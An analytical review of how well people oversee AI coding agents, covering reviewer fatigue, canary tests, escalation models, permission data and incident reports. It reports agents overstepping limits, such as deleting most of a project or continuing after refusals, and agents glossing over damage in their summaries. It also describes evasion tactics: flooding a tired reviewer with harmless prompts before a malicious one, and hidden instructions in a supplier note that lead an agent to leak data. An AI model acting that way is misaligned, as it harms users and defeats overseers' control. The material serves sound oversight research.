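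Planted tests also need harmless decoys, such as a command that deletes a folder of downloaded packages which the developer can easily restore. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, warns that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. Reviewers who know about the tests could get a perfect score by refusing anything that looks alarming. The paper also describes a correction for small samples, which adds half a catch to the number of catches and one to the number of tests. A reviewer who catches none of five then gets an estimated catch rate of 8% instead of zero, which would make d′ infinite.

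The largest obstacle is the number of tests. Paid testers in an experiment by Anthropic caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose a company wants to find out whether its own reviewers decline by that much. It would usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that does not exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). A formula for comparing two proportions, set out in *Statistical primer*, an article on sample sizes, gives the number of tests needed in each group:

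n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(c₁(1 − c₁) + c₂(1 − c₂))]² ÷ (c₁ − c₂)²

Here c₁ and c₂ are the two catch rates, m is their average, and the constants 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the chosen significance level and power. For catch rates of 17% and 5%, n is about 106 tests per group. A company that planted two commands a week for one reviewer would need a year to measure the rate early in sessions and another year to measure it late in sessions. With ten reviewers it could finish in about eleven weeks, but the result would describe the team and not any one person. Larger declines take fewer tests to detect, with a drop from 90% to 50% requiring about 20 per group.

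The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but repeated tests of the same few people are not independent because one careless person can account for many of the misses. A real programme would therefore need more tests than the formula gives.

For the same reason, a single missed canary, or planted test command, is weaker evidence of fatigue than it seems. Mitchell and colleagues call missed canaries "direct evidence of degraded judgement", which holds if the reviewer is normally good at catching them. A reviewer who catches 90% when alert and 10% when tired is nine times as likely to miss one when tired. But a reviewer who catches 17% when alert and 5% when tired misses 83% when alert and 95% when tired, so a miss reveals almost nothing about whether that reviewer is tired. A rule that raised an alert at every miss would do so on about five out of six tests even when the reviewer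 was alert.

A perfect score can also mislead, because a reviewer whose true catch rate is only 74% will catch ten planted commands in a row about one time in twenty. If a company tests 20 reviewers every quarter at the 5% significance level, it should expect one false alarm per quarter even when nobody's vigilance has changed.

A company can respond to a single miss by giving the reviewer feedback or offering them a break, since neither does much harm if the miss was bad luck. It needs a larger sample to make a decision about a person's job or to claim that oversight has declined across the company.

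### When prompts arrive faster than people can read

Tiredness is only one reason for a low catch rate. Another is what Reid and colleagues call oversight saturation, in which agents act too fast and at too large a scale for the people overseeing them to keep up. As the number of agents increases, so does the load on reviewers, who can lose their independent understanding of the task and eventually disengage.

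Arithmetic can show when saturation is unavoidable. Suppose five agents each raise 30 permission prompts an hour, and a careful decision takes 30 seconds. Careful review of an hour's prompts would then take 75 minutes. Even a fresh, motivated reviewer would have to spend less time on each prompt or let the queue grow.

Those two responses look different in the logs. If requests wait longer and longer but the reviewer spends as much time on each as before, the reviewer is still being careful and needs help. If the queue stays short while the time per decision falls, the reviewer may be keeping up by reading less. An organisation that monitored only the queue would notice the problem in the first case but would think the reviewer in the second was efficient.

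To reduce the load on reviewers, Reid and colleagues recommend that automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions, and that people decide on actions that are irreversible or unfamiliar, are likely to have a high impact, or affect the outside world. They also recommend reserving some decisions for people to keep them engaged and maintain their skills. These goals conflict somewhat, because every decision reserved for practice takes attention from the rest.

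When several agents work together, a reviewer can also read every record and still not understand what the group did. Reid and colleagues propose a test in which reviewers take a completed piece of work and reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. The organisation measures how accurate they are, how long they take and which handoffs between agents they miss. This can reveal a loss of understanding that approval times would not show.

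### A model in which more review does harm

If attention is limited, sending every action to a person may be less safe than sending some of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation of this possibility. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. It lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the rest to a human reviewer, whose reliability depends on how many actions they have already reviewed:

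r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))

In this formula, l is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to C reviews, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. After that, reliability falls by a fixed amount with each review until it reaches a minimum, r_min. Turan set the slope at 0.02 and the minimum at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's reliability develops as follows:

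| Reviews so far | Chance of catching a dangerous action |
|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 100% |
| 35 | 80% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 60 | 30% |
| 65 or more | 20% |

Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised. By Turan's own labels, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should not run at all. The model counts the last two groups, 83 actions, as dangerous.

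When the guard escalated all 125, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, because the reviewer was exhausted for most of the list. The best escalation rate was 64%, which let through 42% of the dangerous actions, or about 35 instead of 47, even though people reviewed fewer of them. With a capacity of 50, the best escalation rate rose to 72%, and 22% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% under full escalation.

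Even the best of these results is poor, partly because the guard was weak. It could keep every dangerous action in this set from running automatically only by escalating nearly every safe one too. Turan's claim is that safety rises and then falls as the escalation rate increases, not that the exact percentages are significant.

The fall in the number of dangerous actions caught depends on the order in which actions arrive. In this model, escalating a harmless command does damage only by using up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one appears. If the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, adding harmless ones at the end of the list would never reduce the number of dangerous ones caught. An organisation whose actions can wait could therefore sort the queue by risk instead of shortening it. Sorting is harder when a coding agent has stopped work until someone answers.

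The same formula shows how good a guard has to be. If a reviewer with a capacity of 25 faces 200 prompts in one session, with harmful ones spread evenly among them, the average chance of catching one is about 38%. A guard that escalates only 25 of the 200 makes the system safer if those 25 include more than 38% of the harmful actions, and less safe if they include a smaller share, however rested the reviewer is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also argues for concentrating limited attention on selected cases, but its author calls the benefit a design claim and has not measured review depth or missed defects.

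An attacker could exploit a tiring reviewer by hiding one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. Turan also simulated this attack, and under a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions, it succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. Under a policy that escalated 26%, the attack did not succeed until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions, and its success rate reached the model's maximum of 80% by about 250. The more selective policy therefore delays the attack but does not prevent it. A security team could treat a sudden flood of routine prompts as suspicious, which requires only counting prompts per session.

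### How much of the model is assumed

Turan chose the capacity, slope and minimum of the fatigue curve rather than fitting them to data from real people. Turan also says that the benefit of partial escalation follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. All the results come from the same 125 actions, about two-thirds of which are dangerous, a far higher share than a developer would meet in ordinary work.

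The labels are also uncertain. Turan had a language model judge the actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. Agreement among the three roles, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model labelled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role but only 45 in the cautious role. Because the reviewers were simulated, these results do not show how much people would disagree. If people disagree as much, a company must decide what counts as harmful before it can calculate a single catch rate, and its planted tests should use commands that nearly everyone would refuse.

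The idea of a reviewer who tires came from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which assumes a different curve. Its simulated experts, who classify images, improve during a short warm-up and then decline along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. One starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. Fatigue disappears between sessions, as if the expert had slept. The curve's general shape comes from psychological research on fatigue, and the paper does not measure people reviewing agents.

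The choice of curve affects how an organisation should set its baseline. Under Turan's curve, reviewers are at their best from the first prompt, so tests at the start of a session would measure their full ability. If people need a warm-up, the same tests would underestimate their ability and hide part of the later decline. Turan's model also doesn't account for time. Fifty reviews in an hour tire the simulated reviewer exactly as much as fifty in a week, so the model's capacity of 25 can't be used as an hourly limit.

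The average catch rate in Anthropic's data was 17% early and 5% late. This is consistent with both curves, in which people get worse as prompts accumulate, but it contradicts Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh and therefore treats the simulated failure rates as lower bounds. Two averages can't show whether the decline is steady or sudden, or whether it levels off. Estimating the catch rate at six points in a session, with about 100 planted commands at each, would take about 600 tests spread over many people.

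## Experiments on people who approve agents' actions

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 people each faced one planted test. One test per person was enough to estimate an average catch rate, but not to follow any one reviewer as they tired. Smaller experiments tested each person more than once and recorded how they behaved while checking an agent's work.

### One dangerous command per tester

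Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study with Claude Code. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

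Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated approval, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

Testers would have added little as a second check on automated approval. Automated approval blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six of the 116 that it missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that automated approval blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the ones it missed were apparently hard for people to catch too.

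The announcement omits how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so nobody can calculate their discriminability (d′). Ordinary Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused routine commands at a similar rate, they were only about four or five times as likely to refuse a clearly dangerous one.

The test setting could have biased the result in either direction. Testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have thought nothing in the test environment was worth protecting. A developer working on a live system has more reason to read the prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual, and real harmful commands are often less obvious than the ones in the test. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, which it published in the announcement that made automated approval the default.

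Because each participant took only one test, the average doesn't show how much people differed. Everyone might catch about one dangerous command in seven, or a careful minority might catch nearly all of them while everyone else catches none. In the second case, a company could use planted tests to find the careful people and send them the riskiest decisions. An advantage of testing each participant only once is that nobody could learn from an earlier test to expect another.

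### How much of the failure is fatigue

About 17% of testers who saw the command early caught it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is barely above the 3% rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts of any kind.

This decline is steep, but it accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as the early group, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143. Even if every tester had met the command late in the session, the decline would have accounted for only about one miss in eight. If rest breaks prevented the decline entirely, reviewers would still miss five dangerous commands out of six.

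Fatigue may not explain all of the decline. The early and late figures come from different people, and someone who approves without reading reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner than someone who reads each one. The late group may therefore have included more people who were careless from the start. A reviewer who sees fifty harmless prompts in a row also learns to expect harmless prompts, and a break might relieve tiredness without changing that expectation.

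Even at its most exhausted, the simulated reviewer in Turan's model has a higher catch rate than Anthropic's testers had early on. The relative declines are closer, with testers losing about 70% of their initial catch rate and the simulated reviewer losing up to 80%.

Scaling Turan's curve down so that a fresh reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions doesn't change the best escalation rate, because all the catch rates shrink by the same proportion. But the choice of rate then matters much less. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, moving from full escalation to the best rate would reduce the share of dangerous actions that get through from about 93% to 90%, compared with a drop from 57% to 42% in Turan's original version.

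### When the prompt leaves out the danger

Even an alert reviewer will approve a harmful action if the approval prompt does not show what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who does not know what the file contains.

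The experiment compared four interfaces for presenting such requests. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each interface, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact details of the call | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
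| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

People refused more requests of both kinds as the interface became fuller, but they also got better at telling the two kinds apart. The d′ calculated from the pooled figures rises from 1.26 with the short description to 1.77 with the last interface. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging it may also have helped, but the adjusted difference between the last two interfaces is uncertain, ranging from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about four more. The researchers did not publish a plan for their analysis before collecting the data.

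Even with the barest prompt, the volunteers caught unsafe requests at more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The studies used different people and different requests, so no single cause explains the gap. But the volunteers only had to review requests, half of which were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers were busy with other work and met a single planted command. A company that tested its reviewers in a special session full of unsafe commands would probably overestimate how many they catch during normal work.

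### Defects that passed the supplied checks

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a visible defect and one with a silent defect. Visible defects made the supplied checks fail and were explained in a comment, while code with silent defects passed. Participants had to get a passing result before submitting their work, but were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

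People readily identified the visible defects. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent ones, or 39%.

One silent defect was in a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Across all the silent defects, people ran a targeted test that exposed the defect in 35 of 71 attempts. In five of those they looked at the evidence but did not recognise what it meant, in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it, and in 26 they fixed it. In two other attempts, people found and fixed the defect without a targeted test.

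More skilled programmers did better at this task. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often people used AI agents made no detectable difference. A low catch rate may therefore mean that a reviewer never had the necessary knowledge, rather than that their oversight has eroded. To find erosion, a company has to compare reviewers with their own earlier results.

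A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The first figure comes from twelve people and the second from six, and one more success in the smaller group would have doubled its rate. The difference just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), and the researchers call it suggestive. Over the whole experiment, people caught about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already met a visible failure in that round.

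Feedback may have had a longer effect. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often, but more of those checks were good enough to expose the defect, and participants were better at interpreting the results. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of this. One participant said of failing a task, "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions."

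Planted tests on real agents could have the same effect. Telling reviewers the result of each test may make them more vigilant for a while, which is good for safety but makes the next result a poor guide to their usual vigilance. If the effect does fade after one uneventful task, a company should wait some time after telling a reviewer about one test before planting the next.

### Rules that people write in advance

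If people review actions poorly when a prompt appears, an alternative is to have them decide beforehand what to allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

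One group approved or refused each action. A second group decided only the actions that an automated reviewer passed on to them. These included all seven cases of overreach. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | Automated review | Wrote their own rules |
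|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that gap was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

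The rules themselves allowed few overreach actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to a prompt. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 at the time and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the study took about 11 minutes and the people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved every action. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risks, but the experiment did not test this. Participants reported high control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them, so asking people how in control they felt would not have revealed the weaker protection.

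Going beyond the task is sometimes welcome. All 31 people in the rules group who received a prompt about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved the call, and many may have found it useful. Approving an action they have said they do not want is more worrying. Before the simulated day began, participants judged examples of what the assistant might do. In the rules group, 56 later prompts concerned an overreach action that the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

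This is a small example of an agent's autonomy growing without anyone deciding that it should. The agent gained permission that its user had ruled out minutes earlier, and the log would contain a valid human approval each time. To detect the change, a company would need a record of what people wanted before the prompts began.

Nobody's real money or messages were at stake, and Yan's analysis of individual approvals was exploratory. Yan also recruited some later participants only for the rules group, but the gap was similar among those who joined while assignment was still random.

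Interviews with software practitioners suggest other reasons why people approve agents' actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, rather than growing trust. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the intended limit. A reviewer with that experience might reasonably conclude that refusing is pointless and approve more requests, a problem that rest breaks would not fix.

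### Which signals could warn of poor review

**Time** has more evidence behind it than any other signal, but the evidence conflicts. People in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they recognised a silent defect, and the link between time and success remained after the researchers controlled for round, task position and repeated observations of the same people.

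Comparing review times across different tasks is misleading, however. Participants spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the billing task and fixed its defect 75% of the time, but they spent 8.7 minutes on a scheduling task and fixed its defect 8% of the time. An alert for any review under seven minutes would have flagged the task on which people did best.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people judging a web-browsing agent's wrong answers took almost the same time whether they caught the error or missed it. This result comes from the last of their three studies, each with 12 participants. With the standard interface, participants took an average of 271 seconds when they caught a wrong answer and 252 seconds when they missed one. With the researchers' new interface, the averages were 230 and 234 seconds. A soft limit of five minutes may have reduced the differences.

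The interface also affects how long a careful decision takes. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people decided about five seconds faster when the interface arranged the facts around the action's effect than when they had to work through a log, with no sign of worse decisions. Review time is therefore useful only when a company compares times for the same reviewer, kind of action and interface.

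In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, pauses in typing separated success from failure more clearly than any other recorded behaviour. The share of time participants spent not typing was 1.29 standard deviations higher on tasks where they fixed the silent defect. If successes and failures both followed normal curves with equal spread, an alert set halfway between the two averages would miss about a quarter of the failures and wrongly flag about a quarter of the successes. These error rates are optimistic because the same data are used to set the threshold and to judge it. The measure also doesn't transfer to permission prompts, where a reviewer only presses a key.

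People's confidence has been a poor signal of whether they caught or fixed errors. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who failed to fix a silent defect were usually still confident. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the new interface raised the average confidence of people who had missed an error from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7, although the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface.

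Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. They rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they fixed. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's usual answer, because some people rate themselves highly whatever they do. Reviewers would also have a reason to exaggerate if their manager read the answers.

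**Eye movements and heart data** are of little use as warning signs. In the pooled data, people who fixed a silent defect moved their eyes less often, but the pattern did not hold when the researchers compared successes and failures by the same person, and it reversed for how often the eyes came to rest on something. Signs of physical arousal in the heart and breathing data fell gradually over the session, perhaps because participants were settling in, so an alarm based on them could flag a relaxed reviewer as inattentive.

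The acceptance rate did predict missed errors in one classroom experiment. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied 55 students who used a tool that suggested code one line at a time. The researchers secretly planted wrong suggestions, such as a line that counted down where the program needed to count up. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions by pressing Tab also accepted more of the planted ones. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Time spent looking at suggestions was much more weakly correlated with missed errors (−0.26).

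Part of the strong correlation is automatic, because a student who accepts everything also accepts the planted errors. The correlation was visible because the students' acceptance rates varied so much. On average, each student ignored about 36 suggestions and accepted about 18 unchanged, but some accepted far more. Claude Code users refuse so few prompts that acceptance rates can differ much less between careful and careless reviewers. The acceptance rate is likely to work best where a good reviewer often has reason to refuse.

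**The number of earlier prompts** is the easiest signal to collect, and Anthropic's results give it some support. But testers already missed most of the dangerous commands early in a session, and an alert at the fiftieth prompt would not flag that period. The alert could help a company divide work among reviewers, but it would falsely reassure the company about everyone who had not yet reached the limit.

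The researchers looked for differences after they knew who had succeeded. None of the experiments set a threshold for a warning signal in advance and then checked, in new sessions, whether reviewers who crossed it went on to miss more harmful actions. Dissanayake and colleagues say that their findings do not establish reliable real-time detection, and they suspect that any threshold would have to be set separately for each person.

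A company could run the missing test itself. It could use one month's logs to set each reviewer's threshold for approvals that are too fast, then plant harmful commands in the following months, both when the alert is active and when it is not. Even if the two catch rates differed as much as those of Anthropic's late and early testers, the test would again need more than 100 planted commands in each condition. The company would need another trial to find out whether giving flagged reviewers a break, or passing their queue to a colleague, leads to more harmful commands being caught.

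## Usage data on how much autonomy agents are given

Experiments show how well people judge a command when an approval prompt appears, while usage data show how often these prompts appear. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code suggest that many people choose to see fewer prompts over time. Whether their oversight has eroded depends on what they do instead of reviewing each prompt.

### What people do as they gain experience

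Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's public API, through which other firms build on its models. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval, in which no action waits for a person, in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work from a person's instruction until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic attributes the difference to newcomers checking each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

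The experienced users may have been keener on the agent than most people, and so wanted to give it more freedom from the start. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much they changed.

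The longest turns also grew between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so an organisation that tracked only typical turns would have missed the increase. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. It partly reversed after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people went back from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

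Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is the best evidence that people can intervene less because the agent needs less help. But the interventions are averaged over all sessions, while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks. Claude also judged which tasks succeeded, and an agent can complete its task and still delete something nobody asked it to delete.

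On the public API, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving every step is less practical in a long task, but early mistakes also have more time to spread. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible.

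### Saved permissions and skipped prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic published a second set of figures for Claude Code:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% |
| Plans that users reject | 39% |
| Active command-line users who have written a shell allow-rule by hand (June 2026) | 49.5% |
| Users who have ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
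| Interactive sessions that start in bypass mode | 25% |

In March, Anthropic had reported an approval rate of 93%. If it calculated both figures the same way, refusals fell from 7% to 3% of prompts. One would expect refusals to rise, because people write allow-rules for commands they always approve, which should leave prompts for the more doubtful ones. Agents may have proposed fewer unwanted commands, or people may have read the prompts less carefully.

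Many of the allow-rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow a general-purpose language such as Python, which is practically the same thing. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all users or only of those with an allow-rule. If they are of all users, nearly half of all users have a rule this broad; otherwise, about a quarter do.

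The share of users with a hand-written rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of that growth comes from how the share is measured, because a rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it. A person who wrote one in February still counts in June, even if they no longer rely on it. Anyone counted in the 62% figure also stays counted, because it includes everyone who has ever skipped a prompt in these ways.

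The bypass figure describes current behaviour better, but it counts sessions rather than people, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it. It also doesn't separate sealed test environments from ordinary laptops, a problem it shares with detection rules for bypass mode.

### Erosion or a better strategy

These figures could mean that people tire of prompts, switch them off and stop paying attention. They could also mean that people have found approving every command a poor use of their time and have moved their attention to plans, interruptions and finished work.

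The plan rejections support the second reading, and so does Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions it studied, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A person who works this way will reject plans but approve commands with little scrutiny. This is risky because a sound plan can still contain a dangerous command, as when an agent with a sensible plan to tidy a repository deletes the wrong branches.

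The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on counting interruptions per turn. In the same study, each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, and each instruction from an expert led to about twelve. If new and experienced users differ to the same degree, experienced users would interrupt less often per action, once every 133 actions compared with once every 100 for new users. This comparison is rough because the study rated people's expertise at the task they were doing, and a long-standing user may be a novice at a new task.

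People also interrupt agents for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic found that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the person had enough help to continue alone or had changed their mind about the task. Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include preventing harm, although some corrections may have prevented it.

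Practitioners' accounts support both readings. *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, 20.6% approved by default, and 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring. But 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected the agent, 52.3% checked the result at the end, and 50.5% set limits in advance. Most (76.6%) also reported looking more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

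The reasons people gave for stepping back matter more than the totals. Once an agent had performed reliably, 31.8% paid less attention, which is reasonable if the next task resembles the earlier ones. One interviewee, with three hours to deliver something, would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Both behaviors would show up in a log as similar series of quick approvals.

These are self-reports from volunteers, who probably overstate how careful they are. Seven in ten respondents said they gave permissions close attention, whereas Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

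That low catch rate also weakens the case that oversight has eroded. If people were stopping so few dangerous commands at the prompt, they gave up little protection by switching the prompts off. The loss is greatest for careful reviewers and for actions that finish instantly. Someone watching an agent can stop a slow upload halfway, but a deletion may finish before they can intervene.

Telling the two readings apart requires measuring how often people who oversee by interrupting catch harmful actions. A company could insert a harmless imitation of a dangerous action into the agent's visible work and record whether the person stops it before a real one would have caused damage. It would randomly assign some sessions to manual approval and let the agent run without it in the others. The change of strategy is sensible if people who watch and interrupt stop at least as many harmful actions as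 those who approve manually. If they stop fewer, the change has reduced protection, however often they interrupt for other reasons.

The size of the trial depends on the expected difference. By the earlier formula for comparing two catch rates, detecting a rise from 13.6%, the average among Anthropic's testers, to 25% would take about 190 tests in each group. An easier first step would be for Anthropic to break down the reasons for interrupting by users' experience. Experienced users are probably watching the work if their extra interruptions are mostly corrections, but they may not be if most are complaints about speed.

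### Reports of damaged files

The harm agents cause is another way to judge how well people oversee them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files across 13 products. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

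Failures of user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approving them, and in 31 the prompt did not contain enough information for a sound decision, with six in both groups. The model was a factor in 168 reports and the harness in 218, so human review was often only one of several safeguards that failed.

Extra autonomy can stay in place after the task it was granted for. In one case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

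More vigilance would not have prevented many of the 31 uninformative approvals. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, and approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

The reports also suggest that watching agents and reviewing their work afterwards have limits. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so its own summary is a poor guide to what happened. Of the reports where it was known whether people could recover the data, 40% involved permanent loss. Most users who filed reports noticed the damage at once, but people who never notice damage are unlikely to file one.

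The similarity between the 28% of reports that involve automatic approval and the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode doesn't show that bypass mode adds little risk. The two figures cover different products and periods, nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident, and people choose what to post about. The reports give examples of how oversight fails but can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

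Zhong and colleagues propose having users decide once they can see the consequences of an agent's actions. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen which files would change and accepts or rejects them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were still awaiting the user's review. The trials didn't test whether users would spot the remaining damage during that review. YoloFS still asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files, because a leak can't be undone.

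### Automated approval becomes the default

Anthropic added automated approval to Claude Code in March 2026. At launch, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it was a preview for customers on Team plans, and developers had to enable it. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans, while large companies and customers of cloud providers still had to opt in.

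In October Anthropic announced that the default would also apply to new sessions in most of its other apps on those plans, although its published tests concern Claude Code. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, except for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

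In auto mode, the harness first applies the user's rules. It then allows harmless reads and most edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. Anthropic designed the classifier to receive the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot influence its decisions.

The published miss rates vary with the test:

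| Dangerous actions tested | Missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of overstepping at Anthropic (March) | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data (March) | 5.7% |
| The commands shown to 1,053 paid testers (August) | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier (August) | 7% |

None of these figures is the miss rate in ordinary use. Apollo's attacks, for example, were built to find weaknesses. In most of the March misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A developer who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not have meant it to overwrite the shared history. Developers know what they meant, so they may catch some of these cases on their own projects. The paid testers could not show that advantage because they had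 no project of their own.

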